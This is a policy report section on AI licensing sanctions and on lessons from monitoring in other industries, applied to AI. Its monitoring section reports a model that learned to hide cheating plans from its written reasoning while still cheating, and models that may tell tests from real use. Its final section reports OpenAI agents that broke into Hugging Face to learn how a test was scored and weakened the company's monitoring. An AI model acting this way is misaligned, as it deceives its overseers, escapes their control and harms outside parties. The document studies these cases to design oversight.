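### Why a developer might not believe in revocation

The threat of revocation may not deter a company that can afford its fines. If hospitals, banks and government departments all run on a developer's models, withdrawing its licence would harm them too, and the developer knows that the regulator is aware of this. Revoking Anthropic's licence would also hurt its suppliers and lenders. EconoTimes puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing.

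Bank regulation has had the same problem. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through its American business. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. A conviction could have cost it its US charter. Congressional investigators later found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges, partly because the officials feared that charges would harm the financial system.

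The June export order took two of Anthropic's newest models offline within hours, but customers could move to the company's older models or to a competitor. A threat to suspend one model is therefore much more believable than a threat to revoke a developer's whole licence, and more believable still if operators must keep a fallback ready.

A regulator also needs heavy sanctions that don't disrupt service for existing users, such as a cap on new customers. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the American bank Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size, after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank went on serving its customers, and the cap lasted until 2025. For a fast-growing AI developer, a cap on new customers could hurt more than any fine now proposed. Anthropic's daily revenue at the end of October was about $39 million above its third-quarter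 average. If half of that increase came from new customers, a freeze would have been costing the company almost $20 million a day by then.

Another option is to restrict a single capability. A developer with unreliable logs of cybersecurity work could lose permission to offer that work but still offer its model for other uses, such as summarising letters. The FRONTIER Act already allows emergency orders this narrow, and a licensing law could let the regulator issue similar orders for ordinary breaches.

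If the developer still won't comply, the regulator can supervise a wind-down. The developer would immediately stop taking new customers and give existing ones, say, 90 days to leave. An examiner would check that it kept its logs and safeguards running until the last customer had left, because a company about to lose its licence has little reason to keep paying for them.

Revocation is a much more credible threat against most agent operators than against developers. If a clinic refuses to keep logs, the regulator can withdraw its permission to run agents, and its receptionists can book appointments instead. A hospital that relies on agents to monitor patients would need the same gradual treatment as a developer.

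### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. How much process a company gets depends mainly on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the strength of medical reports and his written answers, and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was enough, after weighing:

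- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

A developer always has a very large interest in its licence, so whether it should get a hearing before suspension will usually depend on the risk of a mistake and the urgency. A prompt hearing after suspension, as in *Mackey v. Montrym*, may be enough for a missed deadline. If the dispute is over whether a safeguard is adequate, the regulator should hear the developer before suspending the licence, unless waiting would be dangerous.

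Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes the licence. The exceptions are wilful breaches and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An AI regulator could invoke the safety exception if a model were attacking computers, but would struggle to do so over a late audit report.

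### Powers that Congress must spell out

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) grew out of a dispute over who pays for monitoring. Federal law let the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers, who record the catch. The agency decided that the owners of some herring boats must also pay the observers, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute expressly required payment from the owners of certain other boats, but had no such provision for the herring boats.

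Lower courts had ruled for the agency, relying on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. It sent the case back without deciding whether the boats had to pay.

An AI regulator could easily lose a similar dispute. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the registration scheme. If the Under Secretary used those fees to pay for resident examiners, that would stretch the statute in much the same way the fisheries agency was accused of doing. If Congress wants the industry to fund examiners, or wants the regulator to have the power to cap the number of customers a developer serves, it should write those powers into the law.

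### Juries and the telecoms fines

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases in federal court. The Securities and Exchange Commission used one of its own judges to find that a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, had misled investors, and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the claim resembled a traditional fraud lawsuit and the fine was meant to punish. After the ruling, many lawyers doubted whether other agencies could still impose fines.

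In 2018 journalists revealed that an American sheriff had been tracking people's phones without court orders, through a company that got location data from the mobile networks. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the networks for failing to protect that data. The fines came to nearly $200 million, including $47 million for Verizon, $57 million for AT&T and $80 million for T-Mobile, according to TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines*. Verizon's fine was equal to about three hours of its revenue.

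The networks argued that the FCC had denied them a jury. Lucas explains in *SCOTUS Delivers 8-1 Blow to AT&T, Verizon in $100M FCC Case* that a company can refuse to pay an FCC fine, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue for the money in front of a jury. Appeals courts disagreed about whether this was enough. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* says the Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's fine because the agency would already have "adjudged guilt, and levied punishment" by the time a jury heard the case. Two other appeals courts upheld the fines on the other networks.

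On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported that the justices treated the fine orders as statements of the agency's views that settle nothing conclusively, so the companies don't have to pay at once. The decision matters beyond telecoms because, as E&E News' *Justices steer clear of energy enforcement in FCC fight* notes, energy regulators use a similar system, including under the Atomic Energy Act, the law under which nuclear reactors get their licences.

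An AI regulator could copy the FCC by publishing its findings and naming a sum. A developer that disagreed could make the government prove its case to a jury. The FRONTIER Act avoids the constitutional problem by instead requiring the Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general to go to court for every fine. The FCC's method is better for minor breaches, because a company that accepts it was at fault can pay without a lawsuit. Neither method is quick if the company fights, and eight years passed between the news about the sheriff and the Supreme Court's ruling.

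*Jarkesy* concerned fines, and an agency probably doesn't need a jury to suspend a licence. An impatient regulator might therefore find it easier to suspend a licence than to collect a contested fine, even though suspension is the harsher penalty. Customer caps and limits on individual capabilities would give the regulator milder penalties than suspension that it could still impose after an ordinary hearing.

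### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Courts have disagreed about whether the government punished Anthropic in 2026 for its opinions. The case didn't involve a licence, but the Pentagon's sanction would have cut the company off from a large group of customers, as a restriction on a licence might.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

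On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Officials had justified all of the government's actions with one four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. The day after the designation became final, the memo's author told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The company had feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

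Lin also applied the *Mathews* test and found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply. The main risk cited in the memo was that the company could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Neither side disputed in court that Anthropic has no access to its models once they run on the Pentagon's systems. A letter to the company beforehand could have cleared this up. Lin relied partly on a ruling nine days earlier by the federal appeals court in Washington, which had required the Pentagon to give similar notice to Hesai, a firm it had listed as a Chinese military company.

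On 25 September, the same appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic, upholding a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under another law. The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law wasn't aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

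Both rulings remained in force because they concern separate orders. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) noted that the government had stressed this difference after losing in California. The difference explains how the courts could disagree about the Pentagon's statutory powers, but it doesn't fully explain their disagreement about the Constitution. They disagreed about the Constitution partly because the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on national security grounds, while Lin found no emergency.

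Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

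The appeals court's reasoning is easier to accept when applied to a buyer than it would be for a licensing regulator. An army has good reason to care whether its supplier's software will refuse an order. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's side argued the Pentagon had to try something less intrusive first and could have declined to buy the model. A licensing regulator isn't a customer, and its decision could cause a developer to lose all its customers.

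A licensing law should allow suspension or revocation only when a developer breaks a listed condition. A change in circumstances, the ground that Lutnick reserved for reimposing export controls on Anthropic, should not be enough. Except in an emergency, the regulator should have to give the developer its written findings before announcing a sanction. The law should also forbid the regulator to treat a developer's public statements, or the terms it offers government customers, as evidence that the developer can't be trusted with a licence.

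## What monitoring conditions achieved in other industries

Penalties give a licence holder a reason to accept monitoring, but they don't guarantee that monitoring improves safety. Regulators have monitored lorry drivers, drunk drivers, factories and fishing crews for decades, and the effects researchers found depend heavily on which outcome they measured.

A haulier complies with its monitoring duty if it fits a working log to each lorry, even if the logs show drivers exceeding the legal limit on hours. Crashes, the harm the rule is meant to prevent, may not fall even if every driver keeps to the limit. Regulators tend to publish figures on compliance with the monitoring duty because they are the easiest to collect.

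### Electronic logs in lorries

Since December 2017 most American lorries have had to carry electronic logs, which replaced paper logs that drivers could easily falsify. A drivers' association challenged the requirement in court and lost. The Transportation Department predicted that the change would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that prediction in a 2021 article, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their control group was eight large hauliers that had fitted the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. According to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, hours violations by single-lorry hauliers fell by 43 per cent, but their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding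 and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent. Drivers who could no longer stretch their hours apparently drove faster to cover the same distance.

Crashes did not fall after the mandate. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that they rose by 11.6 per cent among independent owner-operators and by 9 per cent among hauliers with two to 20 lorries. The study is better evidence that the logs failed to reduce crashes than that they caused more, because it covers only nine months after the mandate and eight large companies are a poor comparison for a driver who owns one lorry. The mandate was also predicted to save very few lives compared with the more than 4,000 lost in American lorry crashes each year, so data like these could hardly have confirmed the effect. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government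 couldn't say whether the mandate had improved safety.

An AI licence could shift risk in the same way. If it limited the number of steps an agent could take before a person approved its work, an operator might redesign the agent to do more in each step. The log would show full compliance, but the person approving the work would understand less of it.

### Locks that test the driver's breath

An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) reports that 44 US states required interlocks for at least some convicted drunk drivers. The device also records when the engine runs, which helps catch offenders who leave the car parked and drive another.

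Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) compared 18 states that made interlocks compulsory for everyone convicted of drunk driving with 32 that did not, using data from 1999 to 2013. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, the states with the laws had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year, 15 per cent fewer than the 5.5 in the other states. The benefit took about three years to appear.

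Other researchers have found effects in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimated that such laws cut the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes by 16 per cent, according to PropertyCasualty360's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives, study finds* (2018). In 2017, McGinty and colleagues put the decline in fatal crashes involving a drunk driver at 7 per cent. These studies measured deaths and dangerous driving rather than paperwork, but none was an experiment, and a state that passes a strict interlock law may also be policing drunk driving harder.

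Interlocks probably did better than electronic logs because they prevent the dangerous act, whereas a log only records it. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is software that blocks any tool call the agent doesn't have permission to make. A hospital could use such software to stop its scheduling agent from opening patients' prescriptions, rather than finding out afterwards from a log.

Drivers can also avoid an interlock by having their charges reduced to an offence that doesn't require one. As Washington State strengthened its law, more offenders fitted the devices and fewer reoffended, but IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* reports that more drivers had their charges reduced in this way. Developers would have a similar incentive to get a model classified as just below the frontier.

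The speed of a penalty also seems to matter. In a 2007 study of 46 states, Alexander Wagenaar and Mildred Maldonado-Molina estimated that suspending licences immediately, before any conviction, reduced drivers' involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by about 5 per cent, preventing some 800 deaths a year. Suspension after a conviction had no clear effect. They measured crashes rather than refusals to take the test, so their work offers little evidence on whether the threat of suspension persuades drivers to take it. It does support letting a regulator impose short, early suspensions for clear breaches.

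### Three trials in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists persuaded the pollution regulator to let them randomly assign factories to different rules. Random assignment makes it much less likely that differences between the groups were caused by something other than the rules.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial involving 473 factories. Before the trial, factories chose and paid their own auditors. Some audits cost less than taking the samples would have, and 29 per cent of the readings that were checked falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors'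 readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if they were more accurate.

*Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) describes a second trial, in the city of Surat, of sensors that measure the soot leaving a factory's chimney. The trial followed about 280 factories, half of which had to send their readings to the regulator continuously. Each week the regulator sent warnings to the five worst performers, and it could escalate to letters, meetings and an inspection.

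The same economists then helped the regulator launch a market in 2019 for about half of Surat's 317 largest soot emitters. These factories had to hold a permit for every unit of soot their sensors recorded, and could buy permits from cleaner factories or sell their own. The rest also had sensors but stayed under the old rules.

| Trial | Monitoring duty | Pollution rule | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
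| Reformed audits | False reports of compliance fell by 80%, but no more factories filed audits | Compliance rose by 2.7 percentage points, possibly by chance | Fell by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Sensor data sent to the regulator | 97% of factories connected | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Permits based on sensor data | Both groups had sensors | Near-perfect compliance with the permit rules | Fell by 20–30% |

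The audit trial showed the opposite pattern from the lorries, with pollution falling although few extra factories met the legal limit. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The average reduction is somewhat sensitive to extreme readings, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few of them are capped. The researchers also couldn't separate the effects of the different parts of the package. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the old rules were more to blame for inaccurate reports than the auditors' characters.

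In the sensor trial, factories obeyed the monitoring duty almost completely but apparently went on polluting as before. The estimate is imprecise, and 40 per cent of the comparison group had voluntarily fitted sensors. Greenstone and colleagues give another likely reason for this result: the regulator couldn't punish a factory based on sensor data alone, but had to send inspectors to take their own sample first.

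Under the permit market, every unit of soot the sensors recorded cost the factory money. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (2025) reports that emissions fell by 20 to 30 per cent and that any given cut cost 11 per cent less to achieve. *Reducing air pollution*, a podcast about the trial, says that many factories in the comparison group asked to join. The trial tested the permits rather than the sensors, though the market couldn't have worked without the sensors.

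The two Surat trials together are evidence against a licence that requires a developer to send data to a regulator with no power to act on it.

### Reported cuts that satellites could not find

From the end of 2013, China made more than 14,000 firms publish hourly readings from their own pollution sensors. In July 2014 it halved the limit on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants in most regions, and cut it by seven-eighths in the most polluted and populous ones.

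*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared coal plants' own SO2 readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. The study had readings from 256 plants, but only 35 were far enough from other plants for a fair comparison. Where the limit had halved, the plants reported a drop of roughly 28 per cent, while the satellite data showed a drop of 19 per cent. In the regions with the strictest limits, the plants' readings fell by about 40 per cent (0.51 on the study's logarithmic scale), but the satellite data showed no change.

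The plants may have falsified data, left out bad hours or moved production to boilers without sensors. Karplus and colleagues note that the penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for excess pollution. The result for the strictest regions rests on fewer than 200 monthly observations, and satellites also pick up pollution from other sources nearby. Still, it suggests that a regulator should strengthen its checks whenever it tightens a rule. An AI developer has little reason to fake a log when compliance costs little, but much more reason if it would have to withdraw its best-selling model after reporting honestly.

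China tried to solve a similar problem with independent monitors. Cities had run the stations that measured their own air, and officials had sprayed water near the instruments or stuffed gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, assigned each firm to particular cities and paid the running costs itself.

City governments also influenced the monitors by giving them other public contracts, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). The chance that a city had given its assigned firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. Afterwards, the firm's stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not fall. The extra contracts appeared only where the city's leader was still young enough to be promoted. Fisman and colleagues calculate that collusion undid between 65 and 130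 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities where it occurred. Cities did not award the contracts at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trials, but the pattern is hard to explain without collusion.

Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would therefore not be enough if they could also sell other services to the developers they evaluate. A consultancy that examines a company's models should not be allowed to earn far more by installing those models for customers.

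### Dirtier air on unwatched days

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many stations sample the air only every sixth day, and for years it published the sampling calendar. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare sampled and unsampled days around 1,193 of these stations, and found the air 1.6 per cent dirtier on unsampled days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when recent pollution had put the county at risk of breaking the national standard. There was no gap around stations that sampled daily, and the gap around the others disappeared when a station closed.

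Local governments may have contributed to the gap. Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the station was sampling. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the satellite passes only once a day and measures the whole column of air beneath it, but the resulting errors wouldn't follow a six-day cycle.

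The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) similarly found that about 36 per cent of the stations that sampled intermittently had dirtier air on average when they were off. The Inspector General found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site, but recommended restricting access to the sampling calendar and screening the stations' results against another source. The EPA agreed to both. *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* (Reilly, 2025) describes an earlier case in which an unnamed Texas entity used state data to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less.

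Sampling every day doesn't help if the people who run a monitor can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where operators seemed to take clusters of monitors offline strategically. One monitor in Jersey City collected a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

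These findings complicate the legal advice for AI inspections. American courts want warrantless inspections to be regular enough to limit officials' discretion, but a company that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. A licensing law could require examiners to visit every developer at least twice a year without setting the dates.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

American regulators used to test new diesel cars mainly on laboratory rollers, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that tracked the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these readings matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

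Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator refused to certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. A manufacturer can't sell a car in the United States without that certification, and the power to withhold it brought out what laboratory tests had missed.

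The cheating cars had all officially passed their emissions tests, but they harmed people's health. Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt estimated in 2022 that where the cheating raised car exhaust by 10 per cent, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9 per cent and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children rose by 8 per cent.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so investigators had code to find and people to question. An AI model can learn during training to tell a test from ordinary use without anybody intending it, so an examiner may find no engineer at fault and no line of code that explains the behaviour. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, which exposed Volkswagen, would still help.

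### Observers and cameras at sea

Observers on fishing boats are expensive, so they usually join only some trips. Chad Demarest, an economist at the US fisheries service, compared observed trips by New England boats with trips the same boats made shortly before and afterwards. In 2019 he reported that crews made shorter trips and landed less fish with an observer aboard. The observed trips therefore gave a misleading picture of the unobserved ones, even if every observer was honest.

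In 2015, Australia introduced cameras, which can cover every fishing trip, in its eastern tuna fishery. Timothy Emery and colleagues found in 2019 that crews' logbooks showed many more discarded fish and more encounters with protected species after the change. Crews had probably started to report what they had previously left out. A regulator that introduces compulsory AI logs should likewise expect reported incidents to rise at first, and shouldn't treat the rise as proof that models have become more dangerous.

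British Columbia has made cameras affordable in its hook-and-line fishery for bottom-dwelling fish by having reviewers watch only a sample of the footage. Cameras record all the fishing, and the skipper keeps a logbook. Reviewers compare a random 10 per cent of the recorded hauls with the logbook. If the two don't match, the reviewers may watch all the footage at the owner's expense. The skipper doesn't know in advance which hauls they will choose, so the whole logbook has to be accurate. Richard Stanley and colleagues checked the figures for one species of rockfish in 2009 against the fish that boats landed, and found that they agreed well. Researchers have much less evidence that cameras have helped fish stocks recover, since stocks also depend on quotas and conditions at sea.

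### Which features carry over to AI

Monitoring worked best in these industries when bad results had consequences and the system had some combination of monitors paid independently of the company, random checks, a second source of data and continuous coverage. Monitoring AI is difficult because the company and the model can both change their behaviour when monitored, and a safeguard against one may not work on the other.

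**Independent pay** carries over well to AI because it changes the incentives of people and firms. The main obstacle is the small number of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its trial, while OpenAI's agreements involve four assessors and Anthropic relies on some of the same ones. Random assignment achieves little with so few, so an AI regulator might have to employ some examiners itself. Software used for reviews should also be independent of the developer. If a developer uses its own model to read its agents' logs, a flaw that makes an agent misbehave might also make the reviewing model miss the misbehaviour. The regulator should repeat some of the reviews with a model from another company.

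**Random checks** are good at catching repeated behaviour. If reviewers examine a random 10 per cent of an agent's runs and always recognise a fault, they have a 65 per cent chance of detecting a fault that occurs in ten runs. They have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting one that occurs once, even if one occurrence is enough to cause a disaster. If they examined one run in a thousand, the fault would have to occur about 700 times to have a 50 per cent chance of detection. In another Gujarat trial, published in 2018, Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of factory inspections and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the regulator's own choices had been better at finding extreme polluters. An AI regulator should therefore review both a random sample of runs and those that look suspicious.

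An unannounced test can surprise a company, but the model may still detect the test. Sampling completed work, as British Columbia does with its footage, is safer. When a hospital's scheduling agent moves an appointment, for example, nothing in the task reveals whether somebody will review the change later.

**A second source of data** may be the most useful feature, and several exist for AI. The regulator can compare the developer's log with the operator's, and check both against the records of the bank or supplier that received the agent's request. These comparisons work only if the agent can't write to all the records. A model's own account of its reasoning is more like the Chinese power plants' readings than the satellite's, since it comes from the system being examined. No independent source comparable to the satellite exists for a model that a developer uses only in-house, although a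 cloud company's computing figures would at least show how heavily the developer was using it.

**Continuous coverage** is cheaper for AI systems than for air quality. Daily sampling costs the EPA about twice as much per station as sampling every sixth day, whereas storing every step an agent takes costs very little. A log that is always on leaves no unmonitored days to exploit. But an agent could still shift its risky behaviour to something the log doesn't record, as the lorry drivers did, or interfere with the log. The log should cover every route by which the agent can act, and the agent should lose access to its tools whenever logging stops, much as an interlock keeps a car from starting.

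AI differs most from a factory in the consequences of a bad reading. A factory manager who faces a fine chooses whether to clean up or cheat, but training a model to avoid a monitor's alerts can produce either result without anyone choosing it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. Under heavy pressure, the model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning while continuing to cheat. A licence should therefore reserve some checks for the regulator and forbid developers from training their models against them.

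## What AI developers have disclosed and complied with so far

No frontier developer yet holds a deployment licence, but several laws already require these companies to report on themselves. Their conduct during a year under the first of these laws, including a summer of serious incidents, gives some direct evidence of how they would behave as licence holders.

### Reporting duties in three states and the EU

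California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

SB 53's main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from models it uses internally, every three months by default.

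The other two state laws are stricter in some respects, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $3 million for repeat violations |
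| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Promised by signatories to the Code of Practice, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws don't cover operators of AI agents. If a hospital's scheduling agent accessed another clinic's records without authorization, SB 53 would not require the hospital to report it.

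### Reports the public cannot see

Developers file their reports through a secure state portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so as of December 2026 outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

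Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this problem. It argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The first public allegation of a breach came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan (2026)). The company read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. SB 53 lets developers write the rules they must follow, so ambiguous wording in those rules works in their favour.

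The EU has even less of a record. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and its cases against technology companies are slow. It took two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act. The public can see who signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none.

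Signatories promise to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. This could cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but the report would be confidential, and the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market rather than to unreleased ones.

### Scores for company promises

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten developers on openness in October 2023, and they averaged 37 points out of 100. A larger group averaged 58 in May 2024. The average fell to about 41 in the 2025 edition, although the criteria had also changed.

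In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers could use only public information, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study therefore measures how well outsiders can confirm that companies kept their commitments, and is weaker evidence that companies broke them.

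Companies can also change what they promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models crossed certain thresholds, according to the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. KQED reported the finding in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. By making promises enforceable, the law may encourage companies to promise less. A licence condition would avoid this weakness because the regulator would write it.

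### Who discovered the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI had linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's engineers had noticed unauthorised traffic in May.

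The victim in this case was a technology company that could investigate the attack and publish its own technical timeline, so outsiders could compare two accounts. They couldn't have done this if the agents had broken into a small clinic that hadn't noticed the attack.

OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigate. OpenAI had said that its models were looking for the answers to a test, and the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent on 4 August, repeated that explanation. METR's report later that month found that the agents' main motive seemed instead to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. The difference matters to a regulator trying to prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers more securely would not remove that motive.

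According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits let them check what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May.

### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

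- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third. The second has an even higher threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, which is the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

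The fourth category is less clear-cut. KQED says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Snow also testified before METR's report came out. A better defence of his conclusion is that the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague enough for a developer to decide in good faith that almost no incident meets it. OpenAI has since disclosed that some of its agents weakened the company's own monitoring, which looks closer to what this category describes.

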